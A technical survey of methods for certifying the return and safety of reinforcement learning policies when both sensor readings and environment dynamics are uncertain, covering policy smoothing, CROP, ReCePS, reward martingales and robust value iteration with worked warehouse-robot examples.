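# Certifying returns and safety when observations and dynamics are both uncertain

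## What has to be proved when both the sensors and the model may be wrong?

A certificate for a reinforcement learning policy is a proven bound on how badly a run of that policy can go. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and the policy is the resulting rule for choosing actions based on what the program observes. Testing shows how the policy behaved in the runs that were tried, whereas a certificate covers every run that its assumptions allow. The two assumptions that matter most here are how far the observations may stray from the truth and how precisely we know the way the world responds to an action. Most published certificates loosen one of these assumptions and keep the other strict.

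In real machines, the two kinds of error usually occur together. Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a warehouse towards a flight of stairs. Its camera slightly misjudges distances, and nobody has measured how slippery the floor is. A useful proof has to allow for both problems in the same run.

### The model and the two kinds of error

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, a starting distribution, and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. An episode is one run of the policy, and its horizon T is the number of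 steps it lasts.

The return is the total reward of the episode. Many authors multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps into the run is multiplied by less than 0.01, so a discounted bound gives little information about the end of a long episode. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) instead adds up the rewards of a finite run without discounting. With or without discounting, the return depends on chance, and return certificates usually bound its expected value, which is the average over the random outcomes.

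*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model for faulty observations, the state-adversarial MDP. A function ν replaces the true state s with a false reading ν(s), which must come from an allowed set B(s) of neighbouring states. The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment still moves from s. If a robot stands 2 metres from the stairs and its camera reads 2.2, it plans for 2.2 metres but moves from 2. The paper gives a three-state example in which false readings cut the return of the policy that is optimal under true readings to zero, while a policy that picks its actions at random keeps a positive return because its choices don't depend on the reading.

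Under transition uncertainty, the agent sees the true state, but the true kernel P is known only to lie somewhere in an uncertainty set U. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP. In Grand-Clément's example, U is the set of all kernels whose entries differ by at most ε from frequencies estimated from data. Zhang and colleagues consider robust MDPs the better model for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length. Control engineers more often write s′ = f(s, a, d), where the disturbance d, such as the unknown grip of the floor, comes from a bounded set. The choice matters for safety because a kernel within ε of the estimate may include a large jump with probability ε, whereas a bounded disturbance can rule the jump out.

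### The joint problem

Put together, the two errors give a single minimisation. For a fixed policy π, one whose training is over and which no longer changes, the quantity of interest is

V(π) = min over ν and P of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1,

where ν(s) ∈ B(s) for every state s, P ∈ U, the action aₜ comes from π(· | ν(sₜ)), and the next state sₜ₊₁ comes from P given the true state sₜ and the action aₜ.

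A joint certificate is any number that provably lies at or below V(π), which makes it sound. It may also be loose, meaning far below V(π), and a very loose bound has no practical use. The formula reduces to the problem of Zhang and colleagues when U contains only one known kernel, and to the robust MDP when each B(s) contains only the true state. The "adversary" who picks ν and P in the literature need not be a real opponent, because a bound that holds for the worst choice also holds for sensor drift or bad luck within the same limits.

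Some certificates bound how much the return can fall instead of the return itself. Yang and colleagues set out to prove that no allowed ν lowers the expected return by more than a threshold Δ. When the kernel is also uncertain, such a certificate must state which return the loss is measured from, because the return without sensor error depends on which kernel in U is the true one.

The safety condition uses a set of failure states instead of a reward. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) include both errors in the condition, which requires the system's state to stay outside the failure set at every time up to the horizon T, for every allowed error signal e and every allowed disturbance signal d.

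To see why both errors matter, suppose the robot starts 2 metres from the top stair and at each step commands a move of half the measured distance. The camera's measurement may be off by up to 0.2 metres either way, and the robot may travel anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 metres for each metre commanded, depending on the floor.

| Fault at its worst | Distance left after steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 (metres) |
|---|---|
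| Floor only | 0.80, 0.32, 0.128, 0.051 |
| Camera only | 0.90, 0.35, 0.075, over the edge |
| Both | 0.68, 0.152, over the edge |

With a horizon of three steps, the robot is safe against either fault alone and unsafe against the two together.

### Why a safe episode and a high return are different claims

Neither safety nor a high return guarantees the other. A robot that never moves never falls, but it also delivers nothing. A policy that earns 100 points in 99 runs out of 100 and falls down the stairs in the remaining one, earning nothing, has an expected return of 99, so a certified floor of 99 on expected return doesn't rule out the fall. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) object to certificates on cumulative reward because the reward mixes safety with efficiency, while an attack often threatens safety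 itself. They add that safety makes sense only for the true state. For example, whether a robot has gone over an edge depends on its actual position rather than its camera image.

A guarantee on return can also guarantee safety if the reward is chosen for that purpose. If the only reward is −1 on entering a failure state, the episode ends there, and there is no discounting, then the expected return equals minus the probability of failure. A worst-case return of exactly 0 then means that failure has probability zero. With any ordinary reward, the expected return no longer gives the probability of failure.

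### Why stable single actions do not bound the episode

Much early work on certified robustness looked at one decision at a time. Proofs of this kind don't guarantee that a whole run is safe. For the robot, it is easy to prove that an error of 0.2 metres in the reading changes the command by at most 0.1 metres, at every step and in every position. The robot still drives over the edge on the fourth step, because each altered command changes the true state from which the next decision starts. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in training, where perturbations compound along a run.

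*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this distinction among earlier methods. Its example of the weaker kind is a 2019 method by Lütjens and colleagues, which essentially guarantees only that the network's estimate of an action's future reward stays stable at each step. A stronger per-step proof shows that no allowed reading can change the chosen action, so the agent acts as it would have without the attack and collects the same total reward over the episode. But this proof fails if any action might change, even harmlessly. *Policy Smoothing* therefore lets some actions change and bounds the total reward directly, using randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the policy's inputs.

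The argument from unchanged actions also depends on the environment responding the same way to the same action. If the floor's grip is unknown, the same commands can take the robot to different places, including places where nobody has checked whether a false reading could change the command.

### Four choices behind every guarantee

Two certificates for the same error size can be impossible to compare, because they may depend on different assumptions about how the errors can behave.

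The error may be limited at each step or over the whole episode. An allowed set B(s) applies afresh at every step, so the camera may be off by 0.2 metres now and by 0.2 metres again a moment later. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses a budget for the sum of the perturbations over the entire episode. If the error sizes may add up to 1 over 100 steps, a certificate for that budget covers an error of 0.01 at every step, but also a single error of 1 at one chosen moment, which a per-step limit of 0.01 forbids. The difference matters more in some tasks than in others. In an example by Schott and colleagues, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from strong corruption of its observations or of the dynamics in open ground, but full corruption on the bridge makes the crossing virtually impossible, so an adversary with an episode budget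 would use all of it there.

An adversary may fix its errors before the run or choose them in response to events. Zhang and colleagues assume that the same true state always produces the same false reading. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) treats both cases, in a model where the agent sees only noisy signals of the state and the probabilities of those signals may be wrong. Its "sticky" errors depend on the state and action and stay the same at all steps, while its "non-sticky" errors may depend on the history of the run. A camera that lost its calibration before the robot left its dock produces sticky errors, but an attacker who watches the robot and picks the moment to interfere requires the non-sticky model. Because a reacting adversary can always choose to follow a fixed pattern, a bound that holds against it also holds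 against fixed errors, but a bound proved only for fixed errors may not hold against a reacting adversary.

The kernel P may also be unknown but fixed for the whole episode, or it may change from step to step. Iyengar drew this distinction in 2005, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reproduces his definitions. A static adversary must use the same unknown probabilities every time a given state and action recur, while a dynamic one may choose new ones each time. For example, an oil patch that stays in one place is a static error, but if somebody mops the floor halfway through the run, the error is no longer static.

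Grand-Clément gives a small example of the gap between the worst return under changing kernels and the worst under a constant one. It has two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One kernel sends the agent to the first state from anywhere, another sends it to the second, and U contains both kernels and all their mixtures. An adversary that alternates between the two can make the agent change state at every step, so the return is 0. Any constant kernel in U gives a positive return; for γ = 0.9 the lowest is about 4.99, out of a possible 10. A bound against changing kernels also holds for a constant one, but it can be 0 when the policy's actual return is well above 0. In sets called rectangular, each state, or each pair of state and action, has its own independent worst case. For these sets the gap closes when the policy depends only on the current state.

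Lastly, the guarantee may hold without exception or only with high probability. Yang and colleagues learn their model of the environment from data and assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error stays below a measured size ε. Their certificate therefore also depends on δ. They estimate an average over random runs by sampling, which adds further statistical error. The bound still covers every choice the adversary can make, but the model's error may exceed ε. Many bounds that look absolute have a similar limitation. If U consists of confidence intervals around observed frequencies, a proof that holds for every kernel in U applies to the real floor only with the confidence of those intervals.

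### Checking a policy and designing one

V(π) evaluates a given policy. To design one, we must maximise V(π), which is itself a minimum, and observation errors make this harder than evaluation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy in a finite model with known dynamics, repeating a one-step update converges to the return under the worst readings. Their results on finding the best policy are mostly negative. Sometimes a randomised policy beats every deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Among policies that use only the current reading, there may be no best one, because raising the worst-case return from one starting state lowers it from another.

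Safety is also easier to prove for a fixed controller than to build into the design of a new one. Lin and colleagues take a fixed controller, its sensor and its state estimator and substitute all three into the equations of motion. The resulting system has no control decisions left in it, and its only outside inputs are the disturbance and the perceptual error. Existing tools for worst-case disturbances normally assume that the controller sees the true state, but they apply to this system after some adjustment. Designing the best controller without access to the true state changes the structure of the game between controller and disturbance, and Lin and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

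Kraske and colleagues instead fix a policy and its lowest acceptable value, then search for the largest error in the observation model that still keeps the policy's value acceptable. This suits an engineer who cannot say in advance how wrong a sensor will be. Their example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its designers derived its policy from an approximate observation model, so it needs validation across the range of sensor behaviour that may occur in real flights.

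## What do certificates against corrupted observations assume about the dynamics?

The main certificates against corrupted observations assume fixed dynamics, except those from CAROL, the method of Yang and colleagues, which allows for an imperfect model. Methods that add noise to the observations compare an attacked episode with an unattacked one under the same transition kernel P. Methods that search through possible actions need a deterministic environment, where a given action in a given state always has the same result. The first certificates on total reward date from 2021, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), a recent descendant, still uses one kernel throughout.

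### Policy smoothing

Policy smoothing alters the policy before certifying it. At every step the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each number in its observation and acts on the noisy version. A tiny error in a reading could flip an action if there were no noise, but the noise already produces many slightly wrong readings, and an attack can only change how likely each one is.

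In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi give the adversary a budget ε for the whole episode. If δₜ is the error added at step t, the attack must satisfy

√( Σ ‖δₜ‖² ) ≤ ε.

This is an ℓ2 budget, in which an error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps counts as much as a single error of 1. The adversary can choose each error after seeing the states, actions and noisy observations so far. Many agents take several recent video frames as input at each step. Here the adversary may alter each frame only when it first appears, not after the agent has stored it.

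Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy reaches some reward threshold when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of reaching that threshold is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p = 0.95, a budget equal to σ leaves a guaranteed probability of 0.74, and a budget of 2σ leaves 0.36. Larger σ makes the subtracted term smaller, but a policy that sees more noise usually does its job less well, so p falls too.

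Repeating this for every threshold gives a certified lower bound on the expected return. If the return is never negative, its mean equals the area under the curve that plots the probability of a return above x against x. Lowering each point on the curve with the formula and taking the area under the new curve gives the bound.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it by running episodes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi run 10,000 for each environment and state their bounds with 95% confidence. The sample size limits what they can certify. Even if all 10,000 episodes succeed, the exact binomial lower bound on p is only about 0.9997, so the certified probability drops below one half once ε exceeds 3.4σ.

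One test in *Policy Smoothing* is a shortened version of the video game Pong that ends at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps. The agent earns 1 for scoring and 0 for conceding. The certified lower bound on the smoothed agent's score, which holds against every attack within the budget, was higher than the score an ordinary agent achieved under one practical attack. The same was true in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps. The smoothed agents also scored much higher under attack than their certified bounds, though the paper leaves open whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak.

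The method failed on the full game of Pong, played to 21 goals. Its formula has to hold for every environment, including one where a single early error ruins all later reward. In Pong, losing one rally barely affects the next, so an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. A sharper general formula cannot solve this, because Kumar, Levine and Feizi construct a one-step game in which an attack achieves their bound exactly. Any improvement therefore has to use some knowledge of the environment.

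### Why an attacker who reacts needed a new proof

Cohen and colleagues proved the same formula for image classifiers in 2019. In that setting, an attacker changes one image before the noise is drawn, so the clean and attacked inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same shape but different centres. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, identifies the classifier most affected by the shift.

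During an episode, the attacker sees some of the noise's effects. Suppose noise on the robot's first reading makes the stairs look closer, and the robot brakes. The attacker sees it brake, infers which way the noise went, and chooses the error in the second reading accordingly. That error depends on the first draw of noise, so the two readings together no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, and the classifier proof doesn't apply.

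The new proof simplifies the attacker in stages without making it weaker in the worst case:

- For any attacker that acts at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm, so random attackers need no separate treatment.
- An attacker that leaves part of its budget unspent can spend the rest without weakening the worst case.
- Consider the last two steps at which the attacker adds an error. Once the earlier history is given, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian cloud with a shifted centre. This cloud has the same spread in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters. One error of the same total length, placed at the earlier step, does equal harm in the worst case.
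- Repeating the merger moves the whole budget into one number of the first observation.

The final attack would work poorly against most real policies. It matters because, on the worst possible pair of policy and environment, it does as much damage as a reacting attacker could do on any pair. The formula comes from shifting a single Gaussian variable by ε.

### Where the environment drops out

The proof compares the probability of a complete history, with all its states, actions and observations, under attack and without attack. Each probability is a product over time steps. One factor describes how the environment and the policy respond to the past, and the other describes the noise. The first factor is identical in the two products and cancels, which leaves

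Pr(history | attack) / Pr(history | no attack) = Π g(ηₜ − δₜ) / g(ηₜ),

where ηₜ is the total offset added to the observation at step t and g is the Gaussian density of the noise.

Because of this cancellation, policy smoothing needs no model of the environment. The environment can be a black box, and its next state can even depend on the whole past. *Policy Smoothing* rightly presents this as a strength, but both episodes have to run in the same environment. If the attacked episode followed a different kernel P′, each step would leave a factor P′(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) that the argument about Gaussian noise does not bound. The factor is infinite if P′ allows a transition that P rules out.

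The estimate of p also assumes fixed dynamics. Suppose engineers run 10,000 episodes on a dry warehouse floor and find that the robot delivers its load with probability 0.95. For ε = σ, they certify a delivery probability of 0.74. On a wet floor, the unattacked robot may succeed only 80% of the time, and the formula then gives 0.44. The 0.74 certificate is correct for the dry floor, but running more episodes there would not make it apply to the wet one.

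In the Atari experiments, the game software randomly makes some of the agent's actions "sticky" so that the game doesn't unfold the same way every time. Kumar, Levine and Feizi point out that without this randomness an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. Such an agent would have a perfect certificate against corrupted observations, since no false reading could affect it, but it would fail as soon as the game responded differently to its moves. So when the dynamics are fixed and predictable, the best way for a policy to be certifiably robust may be to ignore its sensors, even though it needs them when the dynamics are uncertain.

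### Smoothing the whole episode in CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework published at about the same time, limits the error at each step to ε. Its agents use a Q-network, a neural network that estimates, for each available action, how much reward the agent will collect from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

The first approach in CROP treats the return as a function of the entire sequence of observation errors. Over H steps, errors of size ε have a combined ℓ2 length of at most ε√H. If the return always lies between J_min and J_max, the expected return of the noisy policy under attack is at least its unattacked mean minus

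(J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H / σ.

With 500 steps, the horizon used for the Atari games, this deduction exceeds the range of possible returns once ε passes 0.056σ. The paper describes the bound as too loose for practical use.

They get further with percentiles. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without attack, where

p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ ).

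For the median, 500 steps and ε = 0.1σ, p′ is about 0.013. The certified median is then the 1.3rd percentile of returns from unattacked runs. Unlike the previous formula, this bound doesn't depend on the crude range between J_min and J_max. It still stops working for larger errors, because a finite sample contains too few very low returns. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the limit for 500 steps is roughly ε = 0.15σ.

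Wu and colleagues say that their proof for the whole episode requires the noise sequence to be known beforehand and so does not cover an attacker who reacts. This gap can be closed for the percentile formula because the formula has the same form as the policy smoothing bound with a total budget of ε√H, and the proof in *Policy Smoothing* covers attackers who react.

Both bounds allow random transitions, but the return is defined using a single transition function, and all 10,000 sampled runs use it. The assumption about dynamics is therefore the same as in policy smoothing.

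### Searching through the actions that could change

CROP's other approach looks at individual decisions and then follows their consequences. At each step the agent evaluates its Q-network on many noisy copies of the observation and averages the estimates for each action. Averaging makes the estimates change slowly as the observation changes. Let u₁ be the highest average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let uₖ₊₁ be the average of the action ranked k + 1. As long as the observation error is smaller than

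rₖ = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(uₖ₊₁) ),

the agent can only choose among its top k actions. With u₁ = 0.6 and u₂ = 0.5, for example, the best action cannot change until the error reaches about 0.13σ.

The certificate comes from a search tree. At ε = 0, the tree contains only the run the agent would follow without an attack. The algorithm then raises ε to the next value at which some action could change, adds a branch for the new action, and continues the game from there. At each ε, it follows every run that an attack could produce, and the lowest return among those runs is the certified bound.

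The search requires a deterministic environment. Each action in the tree leads to exactly one next state, so one trial is enough to learn what an action does. If chance played a part, the algorithm would need a branch for every possible outcome. If the floor's grip were unknown, it would need branches for every grip the floor might have.

The algorithm must also be able to return to an earlier state and try another action after following one branch to its end. Wu and colleagues stress that it does not need the environment's equations, only the ability to interact with it and to backtrack. Backtracking is easy in a video game that can save its state, but not in a physical warehouse. The bound also applies only to the state from which the search began. In the Atari experiments, a single seed controls the game's randomness from the start of the episode.

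In the game Freeway, the player earns points by crossing a busy road. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the attack may alter each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.2. This is slightly more than the effect of turning one pixel from black to white, but the attacker can spread the change over the whole image. For an agent trained with the RadialRL method and a horizon of 200 steps, the search certified a return of at least 2 with σ = 0.75 and at least 1 with σ = 1.0. In many cases the certified return equalled the agent's return under a real attack, so the search had found the exact worst case. Certification was harder in Pong, where the search gave non-zero bounds only for small σ and small attacks.

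The searches were slow, taking from a few hours to four or five days, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially. For Cartpole and a highway driving task, where rewards arrive at almost every step, Wu and colleagues cut the horizon to 10 steps. The certified policy is also slow to run because it averages 10,000 evaluations of the network before each action, which took between 2 and 9 seconds on their machines. Policy smoothing, by contrast, adds noise and evaluates the network only once per step.

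The averages are also only estimates, and the experiments allow a 5% chance of error at each state. Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of explored states that an attacker could exploit. With 10 such states the confidence is 60%, and with 200 it is practically zero. They reply that real attackers can usually interfere at only a few steps, but their threat model lets an attacker interfere at every step. A stricter test at each state would fix this, and keeping 95% confidence over 200 states would only require raising the margin for sampling error from about 1.2% to 2.0% of the range of Q-values.

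### Comparing whole distributions of episodes

Policy smoothing certifies the expected return indirectly, using thresholds, and CROP's bound on the mean return depends on a crude estimate of how fast the return can change. ReCePS, the 2023 method from *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, certifies the expected return directly. Li and colleagues build on ReCePS and describe its main steps.

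Let p now stand for the distribution of complete episodes without attack, and q for the distribution under some attack. The task is to find the lowest expected return over all q that the attacker can bring about. That set of distributions is infinite-dimensional and awkward in shape. ReCePS replaces it with a larger and simpler set, which contains every q that is close enough to p. It measures closeness with an f-divergence,

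D(q ‖ p) = E_p[ f(q/p) ],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different distances. With f(x) = |x − 1|/2 the result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any event.

Enlarging the set keeps the bound sound, since the minimum over a larger set can only be lower. It also makes the problem convex, so the search over all distributions has an equivalent dual problem with just two unknown numbers. For expected return R and a distance limit ρ, the standard dual is to maximise

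κ − λρ − λ · E_p[ f\*( (κ − R)/λ ) ]

over λ > 0 and κ, where f\*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. The only distribution left in this expression is p, so unattacked episodes are enough to estimate it. Any choice of λ and κ gives a valid lower bound, and a poor choice merely gives a looser one. In their version of the algorithm, Li and colleagues therefore pick the two numbers using a small sample and then compute the certificate from a larger, fresh sample.

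The method handles different kinds of attack budget by setting the distance limit ρ large enough to cover every permitted attack. ReCePS uses total variation and a related measure, the Rényi divergence, to go beyond ℓ2 budgets. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes. An ℓ0 budget limits how many numbers the attacker changes, but not the size of each change. Gaussian noise cannot hide a change of unlimited size, so an ℓ0 certificate needs a different kind of randomness. For example, if the agent ignores each input with probability 0.9, it ignores both inputs in a two-input attack with probability 0.81, so the total variation distance for that observation is at most 0.19.

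For Gaussian noise and an ℓ1 budget ε, Li and colleagues prove that total variation is at most ρ = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. This bound can be weak. When ε = σ, ρ is 0.38, so a success probability of 0.95 falls to a certified 0.57. The policy smoothing formula also applies, because an attack whose ℓ1 total is at most ε has an ℓ2 total of at most ε, and it certifies 0.74. For ℓ2 budgets, Li and colleagues use hockey-stick divergences, a family of distances that earlier work showed to be tight.

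### The risk-averse extension of 2026

Because an average can hide rare disasters, Li and colleagues certify an exponential utility in place of the expected return:

(1/β) · log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0.

For β close to zero, this utility is nearly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, so variable returns lower the score when β is negative. If a good run scores 1 and a fall scores 0, the policy that falls down the stairs in one run out of 100 has a mean return of 0.99, but its utility with β = −5 is only 0.82. The certificate uses the ReCePS method with exp(βR) in place of R.

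Li and colleagues keep the transition kernel fixed in this paper. They write p as the product over time of the transition probability P, the Gaussian density of the observation around the true state, and the policy's choice of action. Their formula for q differs only in the centre of the Gaussian. When they compute the distance between p and q, everything except the observation densities cancels, as in policy smoothing.

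The enlarged set around p contains every distribution of episodes within the limit ρ, including some that only a different floor could produce. But Li and colleagues choose ρ to cover observation errors alone, so the set offers no particular protection when the floor changes as well. They also mention that control theorists interpret exponential utility as a safeguard against model error, but they do not turn this into a certificate for any stated set of kernels.

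To calculate ρ, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation, because an early error affects everything that follows. This reason is not enough by itself, since an attacker may prefer to wait. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the merging argument from policy smoothing proves that the assumption is justified. The argument does not extend to exponents above 2, although Li and colleagues present their method for every finite exponent from 1 upwards. With an ℓ4 budget, which adds up fourth powers, 16 errors of 0.5 use as much of the budget as one error of 1, but their combined ℓ2 length is 2, twice that of the single error. Because the ℓ2 length determines how far an attack shifts Gaussian noise, spreading the attack out is more damaging than concentrating it at the start.

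The experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad, Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.05 and consider budgets between 0 and 1. Risk-averse training generally produced policies with higher certified bounds than training for the plain average, especially at large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again because the policies became overcautious. But most of these budgets are large compared with the noise. For an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, their formula gives ρ = 0.95, which means an attack could alter the outcome of up to 95% of episodes, so the certificate can guarantee little.

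### Reward martingales

All the methods so far rely on sampled episodes or on a search. Zhi, Wang and colleagues proposed an analytic alternative in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023). The idea is to find a function h of the state that never promises more reward than the policy will deliver on average. For a lower bound, h must satisfy

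h(s) ≤ E[ r + h(s′) ]

at every state where the episode is still running, and h must not be positive where the episode ends. Here r is the next reward and s′ the next state. Applying the inequality again and again along an episode shows, provided that h is bounded and the episode is certain to end, that h at the starting state is at most the expected total reward. A neural network can represent h, but somebody still has to verify the inequality over the entire state space.

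The expectation averages over sensor noise with a known probability distribution, which is a weaker threat than an adversary who can pick any error within a limit. The expectation also depends on the transition rule that produces s′, so verifying the inequality requires knowing that rule.

A small example shows how sensitive the result is to that rule. At each step, a robot has a 0.9 probability of earning 1 and continuing. Otherwise, a bad reading makes it stop permanently and earn nothing. Setting h = 9 while the robot is running satisfies the condition, because 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9, and the expected return is also 9. If a slippery floor lowers the probability of continuing to 0.8, the right-hand side becomes 8, which is less than h, so the proof fails. The true expected return is now 4. To cover both floors, a certifier could require the inequality to hold for each, as it does with h = 4.

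### Safety in place of reward

The policy smoothing formula applies to any event in an episode, so it can also bound the probability of avoiding failure. If the robot stays away from the stairs in 99.9% of runs without an attack, then for ε = σ it does so in at least 98.2% of runs under attack. The upper bound on the rate of falls therefore rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 18 in 1,000. The formula never gives a probability of 1, because Gaussian noise occasionally produces very misleading readings even without an attack. Guaranteeing that no allowed error can ever cause a fall requires another method.

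Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) certify safety, as judged by the true state, when an adversary perturbs high-dimensional inputs such as camera images. These inputs do not show the state directly, so the method assumes that the true state is available during training and learns to predict it from the image. It also assumes that the decision process is deterministic, though partially observable. Determinism is as strong an assumption about the dynamics as the one behind the search in CROP, because it leaves only one result to check for a given command from a given position. On a floor of unknown grip, the same command could have a range of results, and the camera could be wrong at each of them.

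### The assumptions side by side

| Method | Errors allowed in observations | What it guarantees | Where the dynamics stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing, from *Policy Smoothing* | ℓ2 budget for the episode; attacker may react | Probability of reaching a reward threshold, or expected return, with 95% confidence | Same environment with and without attack; p comes from episodes in that environment |
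| Whole-episode bounds in CROP, by Wu and colleagues | ℓ2 limit at each step; original proof excludes reacting attackers | Mean or percentile of the return | One transition function defines the return |
| Tree search in CROP | ℓ2 limit at each step; attacker may react | Lowest return from one starting state | Deterministic environment that allows backtracking |
| ReCePS | ℓ2, ℓ1 or ℓ0 budget | Expected return | Same kernel in both distributions of episodes |
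| Risk-averse certificate, by Li and colleagues | ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget for the episode in the experiments | Exponential utility of the return, with 99% confidence | Same kernel P in the formulas for p and q |
| Reward martingales | Random noise with a known distribution | Bounds on expected return | Known transition rule inside the inequality |
| Safety certificate of Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik | Bounded changes to the input | The true state stays safe | Deterministic decision process |

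## Can the worst-case return be computed exactly in a small, finite model?

The worst-case return can be computed exactly if the model has finitely many states, actions and readings, the policy has finite memory, and the adversary can choose each error separately. A computer can work backwards from the end of the episode to find the worst return when both kinds of error act in the same run. The method comes from robust MDPs, in which only the transition probabilities are uncertain. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005.

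### Minimising one step at a time

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman equation says that this value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the uncertain probabilities. For a fixed policy π it reads

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · min over P(· | s, a) ∈ U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

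where the last sum runs over next states s′, and U(s, a) contains every distribution that the next state might follow after action a in state s. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, give the version for finding the best policy. They count costs instead of rewards, so in their equation the agent minimises and the adversary maximises.

The inner minimum is easy to find when U(s, a) consists of intervals. For example, a robot's next move may take it to its dock, leave it where it is, or take it to the stairs, with values of 10, 6 and 0. The probability of the dock lies between 0.7 and 0.9, that of staying put between 0.05 and 0.2, and that of the stairs between 0.01 and 0.1. We first give each outcome its lowest probability, then assign the remaining 0.24 to the outcomes from worst to best, up to each one's limit. The stairs rise to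 0.1, staying put rises to 0.2, and the dock stays at 0.7, so the worst expected value is 8.2.

Robust value iteration starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeats this calculation for every state. For an episode of T steps, T rounds give the exact answer, apart from rounding error. If the episode has no fixed end, each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 1,375 rounds are enough to make the error a million times smaller.

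### Why the uncertainty set has to be rectangular

The calculation picks the worst probabilities for each state and action independently. This is correct if U is rectangular, because any combination of choices from the sets U(s, a) is allowed. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows the probabilities for different actions in the same state to depend on a shared unknown. A fixed policy is still easy to evaluate under that condition, because the calculation can minimize over all the actions in a state together.

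Suppose a robot must cross two warehouse aisles, and exactly one is wet, but we don't know which. It crosses a dry aisle safely with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.6, so its chance of crossing both safely is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The step-by-step calculation assumes each aisle is wet when the robot reaches it, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is a sound lower bound, but it is loose because the two aisles can't both be wet.

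Rectangular sets also make the worst-case return the same whether the probabilities stay constant or change over time, provided the policy depends only on the current state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Iyengar in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*. In an episode of fixed length, it holds if the step number is part of the state, since the most harmful probabilities with ten steps left may differ from those with one step left. Grand-Clément describes such a model, where each period has its own copy of the states.

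### Adding uncertain readings

The robust Bellman equation uses π(a | s), so it assumes that the policy sees the true state. For a policy without memory, this is easy to change. Zhang and colleagues' one-step update for false readings takes a minimum over the readings in B(s). Combining it with the minimum over transitions gives

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · min over P(· | s, a) ∈ U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

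If U is rectangular and the episode has no fixed end, the solution is exactly the joint worst case. For an episode of fixed length, the same calculation lets the false readings and the probabilities change from step to step. If they cannot change, the result is still a sound lower bound on the worst-case return.

Many sensors are better described by probabilities than by a list of permitted errors. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) specifies how likely each reading is in each true state. In a robust POMDP, the transition probabilities and the reading probabilities may both be uncertain.

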